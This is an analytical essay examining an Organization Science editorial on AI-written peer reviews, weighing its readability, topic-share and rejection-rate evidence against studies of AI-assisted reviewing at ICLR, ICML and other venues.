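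One reason for the difference is that a survey of this kind measures the share of reviewers who use AI, while a detector measures the share of reviews that contain AI text. Reviewers at *Organization Science* wrote about four text-entered reviews each over the five years. Suppose AI text appears in 30% of reviews. If the same 30% of reviewers use AI every time, 30% of reviewers are users. If everyone uses it at random in 30% of their reviews, about 76% of those who write four reviews will have used it at least once (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76). The same reviews are therefore compatible with a survey result anywhere between 30% and 76%. The editors could calculate the share of their 2,519 reviewers who have ever submitted AI text, which would be easier to compare with surveys, but they have published only the share of reviews.

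Surveys also include uses that leave no trace in the wording, such as asking a chatbot to summarize a paper or check a proof. But people may not admit to something their journal forbids.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned its more than 17,000 reviewers, partly at random, to a policy that either prohibited language models or allowed limited help from them. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). Under the more permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules did not allow.

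The survey received 1,486 responses, from a small fraction of the reviewers. Those who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer, so the true figures may be higher. But people with strong views about AI, for or against, may have been more likely to reply, which could have moved the result in either direction.

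## How AI-written reviews differ in readability and topic

At *Organization Science*, reviews with high AI scores are much harder to read than reviews with low scores, and this difference is precisely estimated. They also use somewhat more words about theory and somewhat fewer about data, but this difference is smaller and less certain. The two groups of reviews are about the same length.

### Comparing the same reviewers on the same papers

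Gartenberg and colleagues estimated these differences with a regression that has fixed effects for both the paper and the reviewer. Suppose reviewers X and Y both review papers A and B. On paper A, neither uses AI, and X's review is 0.2 SD easier to read than Y's. On paper B, Y again writes without AI, but X's review has an AI score of 0.8 and is 1.7 SD harder to read than Y's. The difference between their reviews has shifted by 1.9 SD (0.2 + 1.7). Dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate that a review becomes about 2.4 SD harder to read as its AI score goes from 0 to 1.

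Few pairs of reviewers share two papers, so the regression combines many indirect comparisons of this kind. It could use 7,570 of the 10,389 text-entered reviews for readability and length, and 7,208 for topics. Only reviewers whose AI use varied from one review to another provide direct evidence of what happens when a person starts using it, and the editors don't report how many there were.

The table gives the estimated change when a review's AI score goes from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals follow from the editors' standard errors.

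| Measure | Change from AI score 0 to 1 | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | −2.39 SD | 0.11 | −2.61 to −2.17 |
| Theory share | +0.251 SD | 0.106 | +0.04 to +0.46 |
| Contribution share | +0.127 SD | 0.116 | −0.10 to +0.35 |
| Clarity share | −0.016 SD | 0.104 | −0.22 to +0.19 |
| Data share | −0.279 SD | 0.109 | −0.49 to −0.07 |
| Empirics share | −0.102 SD | 0.108 | −0.31 to +0.11 |
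| Length | +27 words | 48 | −68 to +121 |

Most reviewers who use AI do not go from a score of 0 to a score of 1. For a reviewer whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the expected changes are 0.4 times those in the table, or about −0.96 SD for readability, +0.10 SD for theory and −0.11 SD for data. This assumes that equal increases in AI text have equal effects, which the editors did not test for reviews.

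### Readability

The editors' main measure of readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher numbers mean easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Suppose a reviewer of the hospital study writes, "The paper does not show why nurses share tasks when the ward is busy." The sentence has 14 words and 17 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 14 − 84.6 × (17 ÷ 14), or about 90. A chatbot might turn it into "The manuscript would benefit from a fuller theoretical explanation of task allocation mechanisms under conditions of elevated demand." That version has 18 words and 43 syllables, so its score is about −14. About 99 points of the difference come from the longer words and about 4 from the longer sentence.

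Whole reviews differ far less in readability than these two sentences do, because easy and hard sentences average out over a thousand words. A drop of 2.39 SD is very large, since on a bell curve a review that far below the average would be harder to read than about 99% of the others.

The same kind of comparison for abstracts showed a smaller difference. In the appendix, Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author and found that an AI score of 1 went with a readability score about 1 SD lower. AI does not necessarily change reviews more than abstracts, because reviews are several times longer and their readability therefore probably varies less. The same change in Flesch points would then be more standard deviations for reviews.

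Reviews with more AI text also scored worse on nearly all of the editors' other writing measures. They contained more jargon and more nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "operationalization". Three of the other measures (the Flesch–Kincaid grade level and the FOG and SMOG indices) add little to the Flesch result because they are based on much the same features, sentence length and long words. The jargon count is more independent because it is based on more than 70 specific terms and phrases, including "synergy" and "leverage".

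Reviews with an AI score of 0 averaged about 1,120 words, and the estimated increase of 27 words is well within the margin of error. Gusev (2026) notes in *Twice-Told Critiques* that ICML's more permissive policy on language models made reviews 5.5–7% longer. The same percentage increase at *Organization Science* would be about 60 to 80 words, which the editors' data do not rule out.

### The objection to readability formulas

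Some colleagues who read drafts of the editorial thought the formulas were poor proxies for good writing. Others suggested that the bad prose came from the people using AI and not from the AI, or that AI helps only non-native speakers of English.

The editors replied in an endnote that all the traditional measures decline significantly with AI use. They see a mismatch between this result and their field's strong belief that AI improves writing. They think the mismatch is worth exploring, though perhaps outside the scope of their article.

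That reply shows that the scores fall, but not that a lower score means worse writing. The Flesch formula ignores word order, so a paragraph with the words shuffled inside each sentence gets the same score as the original. A vague comment in short words would score well, while "endogeneity" counts as a hard word even though it is precise and familiar to anyone who reviews statistical work in management.

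The score also depends on how the software detects the ends of sentences. Chatbots often use headings and bullet points, many without full stops, and software that relies only on punctuation would count a whole list as one long sentence. If that happened here, some of the drop in the score comes from formatting.

The regression better addresses the suggestion that poor writers choose AI. It compares each reviewer's reviews with one another, so a person who always writes badly does not affect the estimate. It does not settle whether AI makes non-native speakers' reviews more readable, because an average across all reviewers could hide an improvement for some of them. The editors tested whether AI helps non-native speakers get papers accepted, but did not report the readability of reviews by the reviewer's native language.

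Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI text will make it harder for editors and authors to act on reviews. This is plausible, since a drop in readability this large is hard to attribute to technical terms alone, and the two sentences about nurses show how a specific complaint can become a vague one. But nobody asked editors or authors to read the reviews and explain what the reviewer wanted. This would be an easy test to run, and a more direct measure than syllable counts of whether they can understand a review.

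### Keyword lists and topic shares

To measure what reviewers write about, the editors counted words from five lists.

| Topic | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Theory | theory, mechanism, framework, hypothesis, boundary condition |
| Contribution | contribution, novelty, research gap, implications |
| Clarity | unclear, well-written, confusing, typo |
| Data | sample, survey, interview, measurement, validity |
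| Empirics | regression, endogeneity, robustness, control variable |

They then divided each topic's count by the total for all five topics. If a review of the hospital study contains 40 of these keywords, 14 of them about theory and 10 about data, its topic shares are 35% for theory and 25% for data. Using shares prevents long reviews from scoring higher on every topic.

The five shares always add up to 100%, so a topic's share can fall even when a reviewer writes just as much about it. If the same review gains ten theory words and keeps its ten data words, its data share drops from 10 in 40 (25%) to 10 in 50 (20%). "More on theory" and "less on data" are therefore partly the same finding.

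Writing style also affects keyword counts. The plain sentence about nurses and the chatbot version make the same criticism, but only the chatbot version contains theory keywords, "theoretical" and "mechanisms". If chatbots tend to express ordinary objections in theoretical language, the theory share will rise even if reviewers' objections stay the same. The editors could check this by having a chatbot polish reviews from 2021 and counting the keywords before and after.

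Some words on the lists can be counted under the wrong topic. "Organization" and "structure" count as words about clarity because reviewers use them to discuss how a paper is put together, but at *Organization Science* they often refer to the paper's subject. The empirics list includes "did", an abbreviation for difference-in-differences, a statistical method. If the count ignores capital letters, every ordinary use of the verb adds to the empirics share. Errors like these would tend to make real differences harder to detect, so the lack of a clear result for clarity and empirics is weak evidence that AI-written reviews discuss those topics about as much as other reviews do.

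A language model can now classify each criticism by its meaning, which avoids many of these problems. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used this approach to identify the strengths and weaknesses raised in 18,000 reviews from ICLR 2026.

### The shift from data to theory

Of the five topics, only theory and data show differences significant at the 5% level, and both differences are modest. If theory shares followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.251 SD would put an otherwise average review at about the 60th percentile, compared with the 50th for one without AI text.

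The evidence for the topic differences is also weaker than the evidence for readability. A strict correction for testing five outcomes lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1%, and neither topic result meets it. That correction is probably too harsh here because the five topic shares depend on one another, but the shift is still only likely, not established.

The appendix also compares the raw keyword shares for each topic in reviews with AI scores above 70% and those with scores below 30%. Reviews in the higher group differ by +5.7 percentage points for theory, +2.8 for contribution, −1.0 for clarity, −6.0 for data and −1.4 for empirics. All five differences have the same sign as in the regression. In a review with 50 keywords, they amount to about three more theory words and three fewer data words.

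These raw figures don't adjust for the paper or the reviewer, so the difference between reviews of the same paper is probably smaller. If one standard deviation of theory share were 15 percentage points, the regression estimate would be just under 4 percentage points.

In its last Substack essay, the Organization Science AI Task Force summarized the result as a focus on "theory over data and methods". "Methods" is accurate only if it means research design. The data list includes many research design terms, such as sampling, surveys and measurement, but the decline in the empirics share, which covers statistical methods, is not distinguishable from zero.

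### What "narrower" means

The editorial also calls AI-written reviews "narrower" than human ones. Part of the evidence is a plot that shows each review as a single point, based on its five topic shares. The editors made the plot with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of texts differ most and uses them as axes.

The horizontal axis runs from reviews that emphasize data and empirics to reviews that emphasize theory. The vertical axis runs from substance (theory and data) to presentation (clarity and contribution). In the appendix version of the plot, the two axes account for 33.0% and 27.6% of the variation among reviews, so the plot omits about 40% of it.

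Gartenberg and colleagues drew one ellipse around 95% of the heavily AI-written reviews and another around 95% of the reviews from the same period with no AI text. The ellipse for the heavily AI-written reviews was smaller. The difference in size was similar or slightly larger in the version with 188 reviews in each group.

A small ellipse means that the reviews in a group resemble one another, not that each review covers fewer topics. If ten AI-written reviews all divided their keywords in the same way, with 30% on theory, 20% on contribution, 10% on clarity, 25% on data and 15% on empirics, their ellipse would shrink to a single point, even though every review covered all five topics. Ten human-written reviews that each covered only one topic would produce a wide ellipse if the topics differed from review to review.

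The shift toward theory is a separate finding. It concerns where a group of reviews lies on the plot, whereas the size of the ellipse shows how much the reviews in that group vary. AI-written reviews could lean toward theory and still vary as much as human ones.

Gartenberg and colleagues do not clearly distinguish between each review covering fewer topics and the reviews becoming more alike. Their introduction calls the reviews "narrower in their emphasis" because they focus on theory, while their discussion of the plot says that the diversity of reviews decreases. Later writers have repeated the ambiguity. Gusev, for example, says the editorial shows that AI-generated reviews "cover a narrower range of topics", which many readers would take to mean that each review covers less. The editors have the data to check whether this is true, for instance by measuring how evenly each review divides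 its keywords among the five topics, but they have not published such a measure.

The plot is also weaker evidence than the regression because it has no fixed effects. The 188 heavily AI-written reviews may look alike because they come from a limited set of reviewers or concern similar kinds of papers. Short reviews can also fall at the edge of the plot, since one with only three keywords can easily have a theory share of 100%. If human reviews include more very short ones, their ellipse will be wider for that reason alone.

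### Similarity among AI reviews at other venues

Larger studies of other venues do find that AI-written reviews resemble one another. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, using Pangram's labels to separate the fully AI-generated ones from the rest. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how similar these lists were for reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the others.

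That gap is 0.29 SD, about the same size as the topic shifts at *Organization Science*. It appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. Boilerplate in the summaries does not explain it, because the gap grew to 0.35 SD when the researchers looked only at the sections on weaknesses and questions.

Stock phrases probably explain some of it. Baumann and colleagues also had AI agents review 60 of the papers, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of them. The most common phrases in the conference's actual reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

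An editor asks two or three people to review a paper in the hope that they will notice different problems, so similar criticisms matter more to the editor than similar wording. To measure how much criticisms overlap, Gusev had a language model list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer of the hospital study raises eight problems, another raises five, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

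At ICLR, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Across five journal sources in medicine, biology, physics and geoscience, the gap was 5.4 points. At two of the five, *BMC Medicine* and SciPost, the gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Gusev also tested whether AI rewording alone could explain the gap, a check that the keyword counts lack. Having a language model polish human reviews from before 2023 raised the overlap between them by only 0.5 points, and having it fully rewrite them from an outline raised it by 0.9 points, so style explains only part of the gap. However, the study compared reviews of the same paper, not reviews by the same reviewer, so it cannot rule out that people who use AI would have raised more common criticisms anyway.

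The ICLR figures also show that a paper's reviews can become less varied as a set even when each review covers as much as before. Between the 2026 and 2027 conferences, the average number of problems per review rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3, but the number of different problems that three reviewers found together fell from 19.9 to 19.0. The editors' plot may reflect something similar, but it compares topics across papers, so it cannot show whether two reviewers of one paper made the same points.

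### What AI reviews notice and miss

The editors contrast their result with earlier research that found a "strong overlap" between AI and human reviews. In the best-known example, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 from ICLR, then matched its comments with those of the human reviewers.

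GPT-4's comments overlapped with an individual reviewer's by an average of 30.85% for the Nature-family journals and 39.23% for ICLR. The overlap between two human reviewers was 28.58% and 35.25%, respectively. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a human reviewer about as often as another human did, though most comments had no match.

GPT-4's comments were specific to the paper it reviewed. When the researchers compared its feedback with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and category, the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%.

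This is consistent with the editors' plot, because a model can raise many of the same points as a human reviewer of each paper and still produce reviews that vary less from paper to paper. The two findings may be related, since a reviewer who mostly raises common points will agree well with others and add little that is new. GPT-4 was more likely to raise a problem if several human reviewers had also raised it. In the Nature-family sample, it made 11% of the points raised by one reviewer and 32% of those raised by three or more.

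Results for newer models are similar. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that human reviewers made about Nature-family papers, and three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%. For 74.0% of the AI reviewers' points, at least one human reviewer had made the same point.

In the 2023 study, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was 10.69 times less likely than human reviewers to comment on a paper's novelty and 7.27 times more likely to comment on its implications. The editors' contribution list includes both "novelty" and "implications". If AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* follow the same pattern, the two differences would partly cancel out in the count, and the small, uncertain result for contribution could hide the fact that these reviews discuss novelty less often than human reviews do.

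In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to review 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. They compared the strengths and weaknesses in those reviews with the ones experts had identified. Both the models and the experts focused most on whether the work was technically sound. But the models rarely listed a lack of novelty as a weakness, even though they often praised novelty as a strength.

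Shin and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the models scored 0.95 for weaknesses in technical soundness, but between 0.01 and 0.12 for weaknesses in novelty. The researchers did not check whether the criticisms were correct. They tested early models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but they are still relevant to the editors' data, which cover the years when reviewers were using models of that generation. A keyword count would miss this pattern because it counts "novel" toward contribution whether the reviewer is praising the idea or denying that it is new.

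Neither study found the tilt toward theory. The models Shin and colleagues tested concentrated on methods and experiments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews more often proposed additional experiments or analyses, while human reviewers more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text. If chatbots reviewed management papers the same way, the data and empirics shares should have gone up.

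The difference may come from the field. Management journals have long expected papers to make a theoretical contribution, and a chatbot asked for a review in the style of such a journal might produce the kind of comments most common in its training data. The difference may also come from how people use the tools. The researchers gave models a whole paper and asked for a complete review, while a reviewer at *Organization Science* might check the data personally and ask a chatbot to expand a few remarks about theory. Because the emphasis on theory was found among one journal's reviewers and their tools, AI reviews elsewhere may not share it.

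*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* also found a median of 36 separate concerns per GPT review and 11 per human review. GPT raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns classed as essential but only 12% of their minor ones. A narrower AI review can therefore still raise many more concerns than a human one.

A long review that covers many topics can still miss things. At the AI conference AAAI-26, which added an AI review to the human ones, 49.4% of survey respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites a comparison of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. AI reviewers may also focus on different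 parts of a paper. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, cited by Gusev, found that language models drew more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices.

### Whether the reviews are "less thoughtful"

The editorial does not report that the AI-written reviews were less thoughtful, although press accounts have also called them that. The study did not measure thoughtfulness, and the editors did not check whether the criticisms in the reviews were correct or ask authors whether they were useful.

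Some coverage claimed less. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), a release from Pierce's university, reported the differences in readability and topic but made no claim about how thoughtful the reviews were. Rediff repeated the editors' description, "less well-written and narrower".

The idea that AI-written reviews contain less thought probably comes from the editors' remarks about writing in general. Gartenberg, quoted by The Brighter Side of News, said that "people think as they write" and that people who don't write are not thinking as deeply. The Organization Science AI Task Force also calls writing "a form of thinking" and worries that chatbots remove a useful struggle.

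Gartenberg and colleagues come closest to the claim in an endnote. They cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which using AI raised people's confidence regardless of the quality of the result. They suggest that people who hand over their writing to AI may not notice that the text lacks coherence and depth, and that this "may be" what AI scores above 30% capture in papers and reviews. They cannot test this hypothesis with either the Flesch score or the topic shares.

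The shift in topic also doesn't show whether AI-written reviews are better or worse. The Brighter Side of News suggested that a review with too much theory and too little about evidence may give a "thinner account" of a paper's problems. This could well be true for a statistical study with a flawed sample, but more attention to theory would improve a review of a paper with sound data and a confused argument.

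To test the claim, someone who knows the subject has to judge the individual criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists did this for reviews of Nature-family papers. They found the points raised only by AI reviewers no less correct or well supported than the rest, but less often considered them highly significant. Those AI systems worked alone, and nobody has yet judged criticisms this way in the mixed human and AI reviews that *Organization Science* receives. The journal's senior editors could rate a sample of them without seeing the AI scores.

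## Whether AI-written reviews changed editors' decisions

Editors at *Organization Science* rejected papers at about the same rate whether or not the reviews contained much AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues infer that editors are ignoring AI-written reviews, but the published results would look the same if editors followed those reviews and the reviews recommended rejection about as often as human-written ones.

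### The test of rejection rates

Gartenberg and colleagues averaged the AI scores of the reviews for each of 3,470 papers sent to reviewers. They estimated how the probability of rejection changed with that average and with the paper's own AI score. The table shows the change in that probability as each score goes from 0 to 1, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Comparison among papers from the same | Reviews' average AI score | Paper's AI score |
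|---|---|---|
| Quarter | +0.033 (0.061) | +0.109 (0.027) |
| Quarter and deputy editor or editor-in-chief | +0.037 (0.061) | +0.103 (0.024) |
| Quarter, deputy editor or editor-in-chief, and senior editor | +0.046 (0.065) | +0.113 (0.035) |

In the last row, editors rejected wholly AI-written papers about 11 percentage points more often than papers with no AI text, from a base of about 75%. The matching estimate for reviews is 4.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Based on the 95% interval (4.6 ± 1.96 × 6.5 points), wholly AI-written reviews could have lowered a paper's chance of rejection by up to about 8 points or raised it by up to about 17.

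Few papers come near that extreme, since the average AI score of a paper's reviews was about 0.07. Suppose one of a paper's two reviews contains no AI text. If the other scores 0.4, the average rises by 0.2 and the interval shrinks to between −1.6 and +3.5 points. If the other is wholly AI-written, the interval runs from −4 to +9 points. The test is fairly good evidence that moderate use of AI in one review had little effect on the rejection rate, but much weaker evidence about the effect of heavily AI-written reviews.

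In another check, the editors replaced the average score with a yes-or-no measure of whether a paper had received at least one heavily AI-written review. They report similar results but don't give the numbers. Even if each of the roughly 188 such reviews went to a different paper, they would cover only about 5% of the sample. In a group that small, chance alone could move a 75% rejection rate by about 6 points in either direction.

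The estimates in the table do not support the conclusion that AI text matters in papers but not in reviews. In the fullest model, the interval for papers is 0.04 to 0.18, which overlaps heavily with the interval for reviews. The two coefficients differ by 0.067, less than one standard error of the difference if the estimates are roughly independent.

The averages leave out reviews submitted as PDFs, so a paper with one text-entered review and one PDF gets the score of the text-entered review alone. This adds some noise, and random errors of this kind tend to bias an estimate toward zero.

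### The editors' explanation

Gartenberg and colleagues think it "very likely" that editors ignore AI-written reviews and rely on their own judgment or on the human reviewers. In its last essay, the Organization Science AI Task Force wrote without qualification that editors are relying on human reviews and their own judgment.

Gartenberg described the process a little differently in remarks quoted by The Brighter Side of News, which credits its quotations only to "source material". In this account, editors read the AI-written reviews rather than identifying them as such and throwing them out, but the reviews are "not informing the editor's ultimate recommendation".

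Senior editors may plausibly have given AI-written reviews less weight. A senior editor knows the subject, has read the paper and usually has at least one review with little AI text. An editor who finds a review vague can discount it without suspecting that AI wrote it. But the editorial reports no survey of senior editors and no comparison of their decision letters with the reviews. Decision letters often explain which of the reviewers' points mattered most, so such a comparison could show whether editors take up fewer points from AI-written reviews.

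The Brighter Side of News also reports a stronger result, that decisions correlated with human reviews but not with AI-heavy ones. Neither the editorial nor its online appendix contains a test of this. The claim may come from an unpublished analysis or from a loose reading of the rejection-rate test, which measures how much AI text the reviews contained, not what they recommended.

### Other explanations for the result

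AI-written reviews may recommend the same outcomes as human ones. Suppose both kinds recommend rejection for 75% of papers. An editor who follows every AI-written review will reject 75% of papers, and so will an editor who follows only the human ones. The regression would give a coefficient of about zero in both cases.

The two editors might still reject different papers. If AI-written reviews recommended rejecting a random 75% of papers, an editor who followed them would reject many good papers and keep many weak ones, but the overall rejection rate would not change. The test can therefore detect whether AI-written reviews are harsher or more lenient on average, but not whether they make decisions less accurate.

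Comparing reviewers' recommendations with editors' decisions could largely show whether AI-written reviews changed those decisions, but none of the published tables uses the recommendations. The journal's editors could take the papers on which a human reviewer and an AI-assisted one disagreed and count how often the senior editor agreed with each. If editors ignore AI-written reviews, the recommendations that came with those reviews should barely improve a prediction of the editor's decision based on the human reviewers' recommendations.

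The comparison would also need a baseline for human reviews. An editor who has three reports and has read the paper independently may not give any one report much weight, so a small effect from an AI-written review would be unremarkable if a typical human review also had a small effect.

### How well AI-written reviews match decisions at conferences

ICLR publishes its reviews, scores and decisions, so outsiders can make the comparison that is missing at *Organization Science*. Baumann and colleagues made it for 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026 that had at least one human and one AI-generated review. They measured how well the average human score and the average AI score predicted acceptance. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI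 scores, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Part of that gap may reflect the number of reviews. ICLR papers had almost four reviews each and most reviews were human, so the human average was usually based on more reviews and was less noisy.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, avoided this problem by looking at reviews one at a time. They counted a review as matching the decision if it scored an accepted paper above 5 out of 10, or a rejected paper at 5 or below. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, 77.7% of human reviews matched, compared with 73.8% of reviews that showed signs of AI text.

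At ICLR, AI-written reviews predicted decisions, though somewhat less well than human reviews did. This makes it more likely that AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* were also related to decisions. The ICLR results do not show how much the area chairs, who play roughly the role of senior editors, relied on these reviews. A review can match a decision because it persuaded the area chair or because the area chair independently noticed the same flaws.

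Sharma and colleagues also found signs of AI use in about 49% of the summaries that area chairs wrote to justify decisions at ICLR 2025. Across 2024 and 2025, papers with such summaries had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with similar review scores in the same research area. But area chairs do not seem to have simply adopted a chatbot's verdict. When GPT-4o wrote its own summaries for 230 of the 2025 papers, it accepted 19.1% of them, while 46.5% were actually accepted. The *Organization Science* editorial gives no AI scores for decision letters, so it doesn't show how much editors relied on chatbots in forming their "own judgment".

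### Whether AI-assisted reviews raise scores and acceptance

The best-known early evidence suggested that AI-assisted reviews helped papers get accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. On average it was 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale.

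To estimate the effect on acceptance, researchers paired papers on similar topics. One paper in each pair had exactly one AI-assisted review, the other had none, and all their scores but one matched. For example, both papers might have a 5 and a 6 from human reviewers, while the third review was AI-assisted for one and human for the other. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

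Sharma and colleagues later found that the higher scores from AI-assisted reviews went mainly to weak papers. They used one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. When that first reviewer had scored a paper 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did. For better papers, the gap almost disappeared. Extra points rarely get a paper accepted when it is far below the acceptance threshold, so AI-assisted reviews can raise average scores with little effect on decisions.

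The person using the AI also seems to matter. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers on its own, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. It scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, whereas the scores in real AI-assisted reviews were only about 0.24 points higher. Reviewers may have overruled the model, or formed their own view and used AI only to write it up. If reviewers at *Organization Science* do the same, their recommendations would resemble other reviewers' even where their prose differs.

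In both studies, reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more lenient or less confident about criticizing a paper. The ICML 2026 experiment reported by Dudík and colleagues addressed this weakness with random assignment. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted limited AI use by reviewers, the organizers moved a random 1,686 to reviewers under a complete ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale.

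Many reviewers broke the ban, so the experiment compared more AI use with less. In a sample of reviews, Pangram found AI text in about 41% of reviews for papers under the ban and 63% of reviews for other papers. Papers had nearly four reviews each, so those not under the ban received about 0.8 more reviews with AI text on average. The 95% interval for the effect on acceptance is roughly −2.7 to +1.7 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 3.1 points from a single AI-assisted review.

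The results may differ because the earlier study did not fully control for differences between reviewers, or because models and reviewers' habits changed in two years. ICML also allowed reviewers to use AI only to understand papers and polish text, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviews in which a chatbot supplied the verdict.

The experiment also bears on Gartenberg's account of how editors read. Area chairs rated the quality of the reviews they received. On papers with reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, they rated reviews written under the looser and stricter policies almost identically, with a difference of 0.007 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

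Conferences are an imperfect guide to a management journal, where a senior editor handles far fewer papers and can rely more on written comments than on scores. Still, given the newer evidence, AI-assisted reviewers at *Organization Science* may have recommended much the same outcomes as their colleagues, and this is at least as likely as editors having disregarded them.

### How authors can lose when the decision stays the same

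Reviews influence editors' decisions and guide authors' revisions. After ChatGPT's release, *Organization Science* invited revisions to 485 papers, and their authors had to interpret and answer the reviewers' requests.

Suppose the senior editor invites a revision of the hospital study because a human reviewer liked the question but wanted to know how the authors chose the wards. Another review, written largely by AI, includes a request for a fuller theoretical framework. The editor may disregard that request, but unless the editor says so in the decision letter, the authors will probably treat it as a condition of acceptance. They could spend weeks of their six months on a new theory section and have less time to fix the sample. Gartenberg and colleagues warn of this effect because the AI-written reviews they studied focus more on theory and less on data.

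Rejected authors can also lose out. Editors reject about three-quarters of the papers they send to reviewers, and many authors use the reports to improve the paper before trying another journal. If one of two reports is too vague to act on, the authors have waited months for half the expert advice they expected. The Task Force similarly says that authors now receive fewer good reports.

The editors have not measured either effect. Their test covers only the decision on the first submission, so it would not detect a paper that was invited for revision and then got worse because its authors followed poor advice. The editors could check whether papers with heavily AI-written first reviews fared worse in the next round, and whether their revisions put more emphasis on theory and less on data. Meanwhile, a senior editor can protect authors by telling them which comments to set aside, though this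 adds work on each paper.

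## The reviewer pool and the editors' workload

Submissions to *Organization Science* have grown sharply since ChatGPT's release, but the average active reviewer still writes about as many reviews for the journal as before. Most of the extra work has fallen on volunteer editors, who now reject far more papers before review. AI-written reviews probably add to that work, but nobody has measured by how much. Nor has anyone shown that overwork led reviewers to use AI.

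### The 2,519 reviewers

Between January 2021 and February 2026, 2,519 people entered at least one review as text. They averaged about four reviews each, or one every 15 months. The count excludes anyone who only uploaded PDFs and includes people whose only review was in 2021.

Far fewer people are active at any one time. In the appendix, Gartenberg and colleagues chart the number of active reviewers and their average load for each quarter from 2021 to 2025. The axes end at 650 reviewers and 1.5 reviews each, so neither figure went higher. If "active" means submitting at least one review that quarter, the average load was between 1 and 1.5. The journal received about 500 text-entered reviews a quarter, or about 640 with the PDFs, so a typical quarter had somewhere between 335 and 640 active reviewers, at most about a quarter of the 2,519.

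According to the editorial, the average load per reviewer stayed roughly steady as submissions grew. It is hard to tell from that average whether reviewers are leaving. If 100 reviewers quit and 100 new ones replace them, the number of active reviewers and the average load both stay the same.

### Screening before review

Desk rejection saves reviewers' time but takes up editors' time. After ChatGPT's release, editors desk-rejected 2,240 of 4,715 papers and sent the other 2,475 to reviewers. The table below uses counts from Gartenberg and colleagues and splits the papers at an AI score of 30%, above which outcomes got worse.

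| Papers since ChatGPT's release | AI score below 30% | AI score of 30% or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 3,525 | 1,190 | 4,715 |
| Desk rejections | 1,504 | 736 | 2,240 |
| Sent to review | 2,021 | 454 | 2,475 |
| Rejections after review | 1,436 | 305 | 1,741 |
| Invitations to revise | 430 | 55 | 485 |

Papers scoring 30% or more made up 25% of submissions and 33% of desk rejections, but 18% of the papers sent to reviewers. Editors desk-rejected 62% of these higher-scoring papers and 43% of the rest, a gap of 19 percentage points. The editorial reports a gap of "nearly 30" points, which is closer to the 27-point difference between papers in the top band and those below 30%.

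Each reviewed paper needs at least two reviews, so the 736 desk rejections of higher-scoring papers saved reviewers at least 1,472 reviews. If editors had desk-rejected higher-scoring papers at the 43% rate for lower-scoring ones, they would still have rejected 508. The higher rate kept another 228 papers from reviewers and saved at least 456 reviews, or about 12 a month.

Among papers that reached reviewers and had a recorded decision, editors invited revisions of 15% of the higher-scoring papers (55 of 360) and 23% of the lower-scoring ones (430 of 1,866). Reviewers therefore assessed about 6.5 higher-scoring papers for each invitation to revise, compared with about 4.3 lower-scoring papers.

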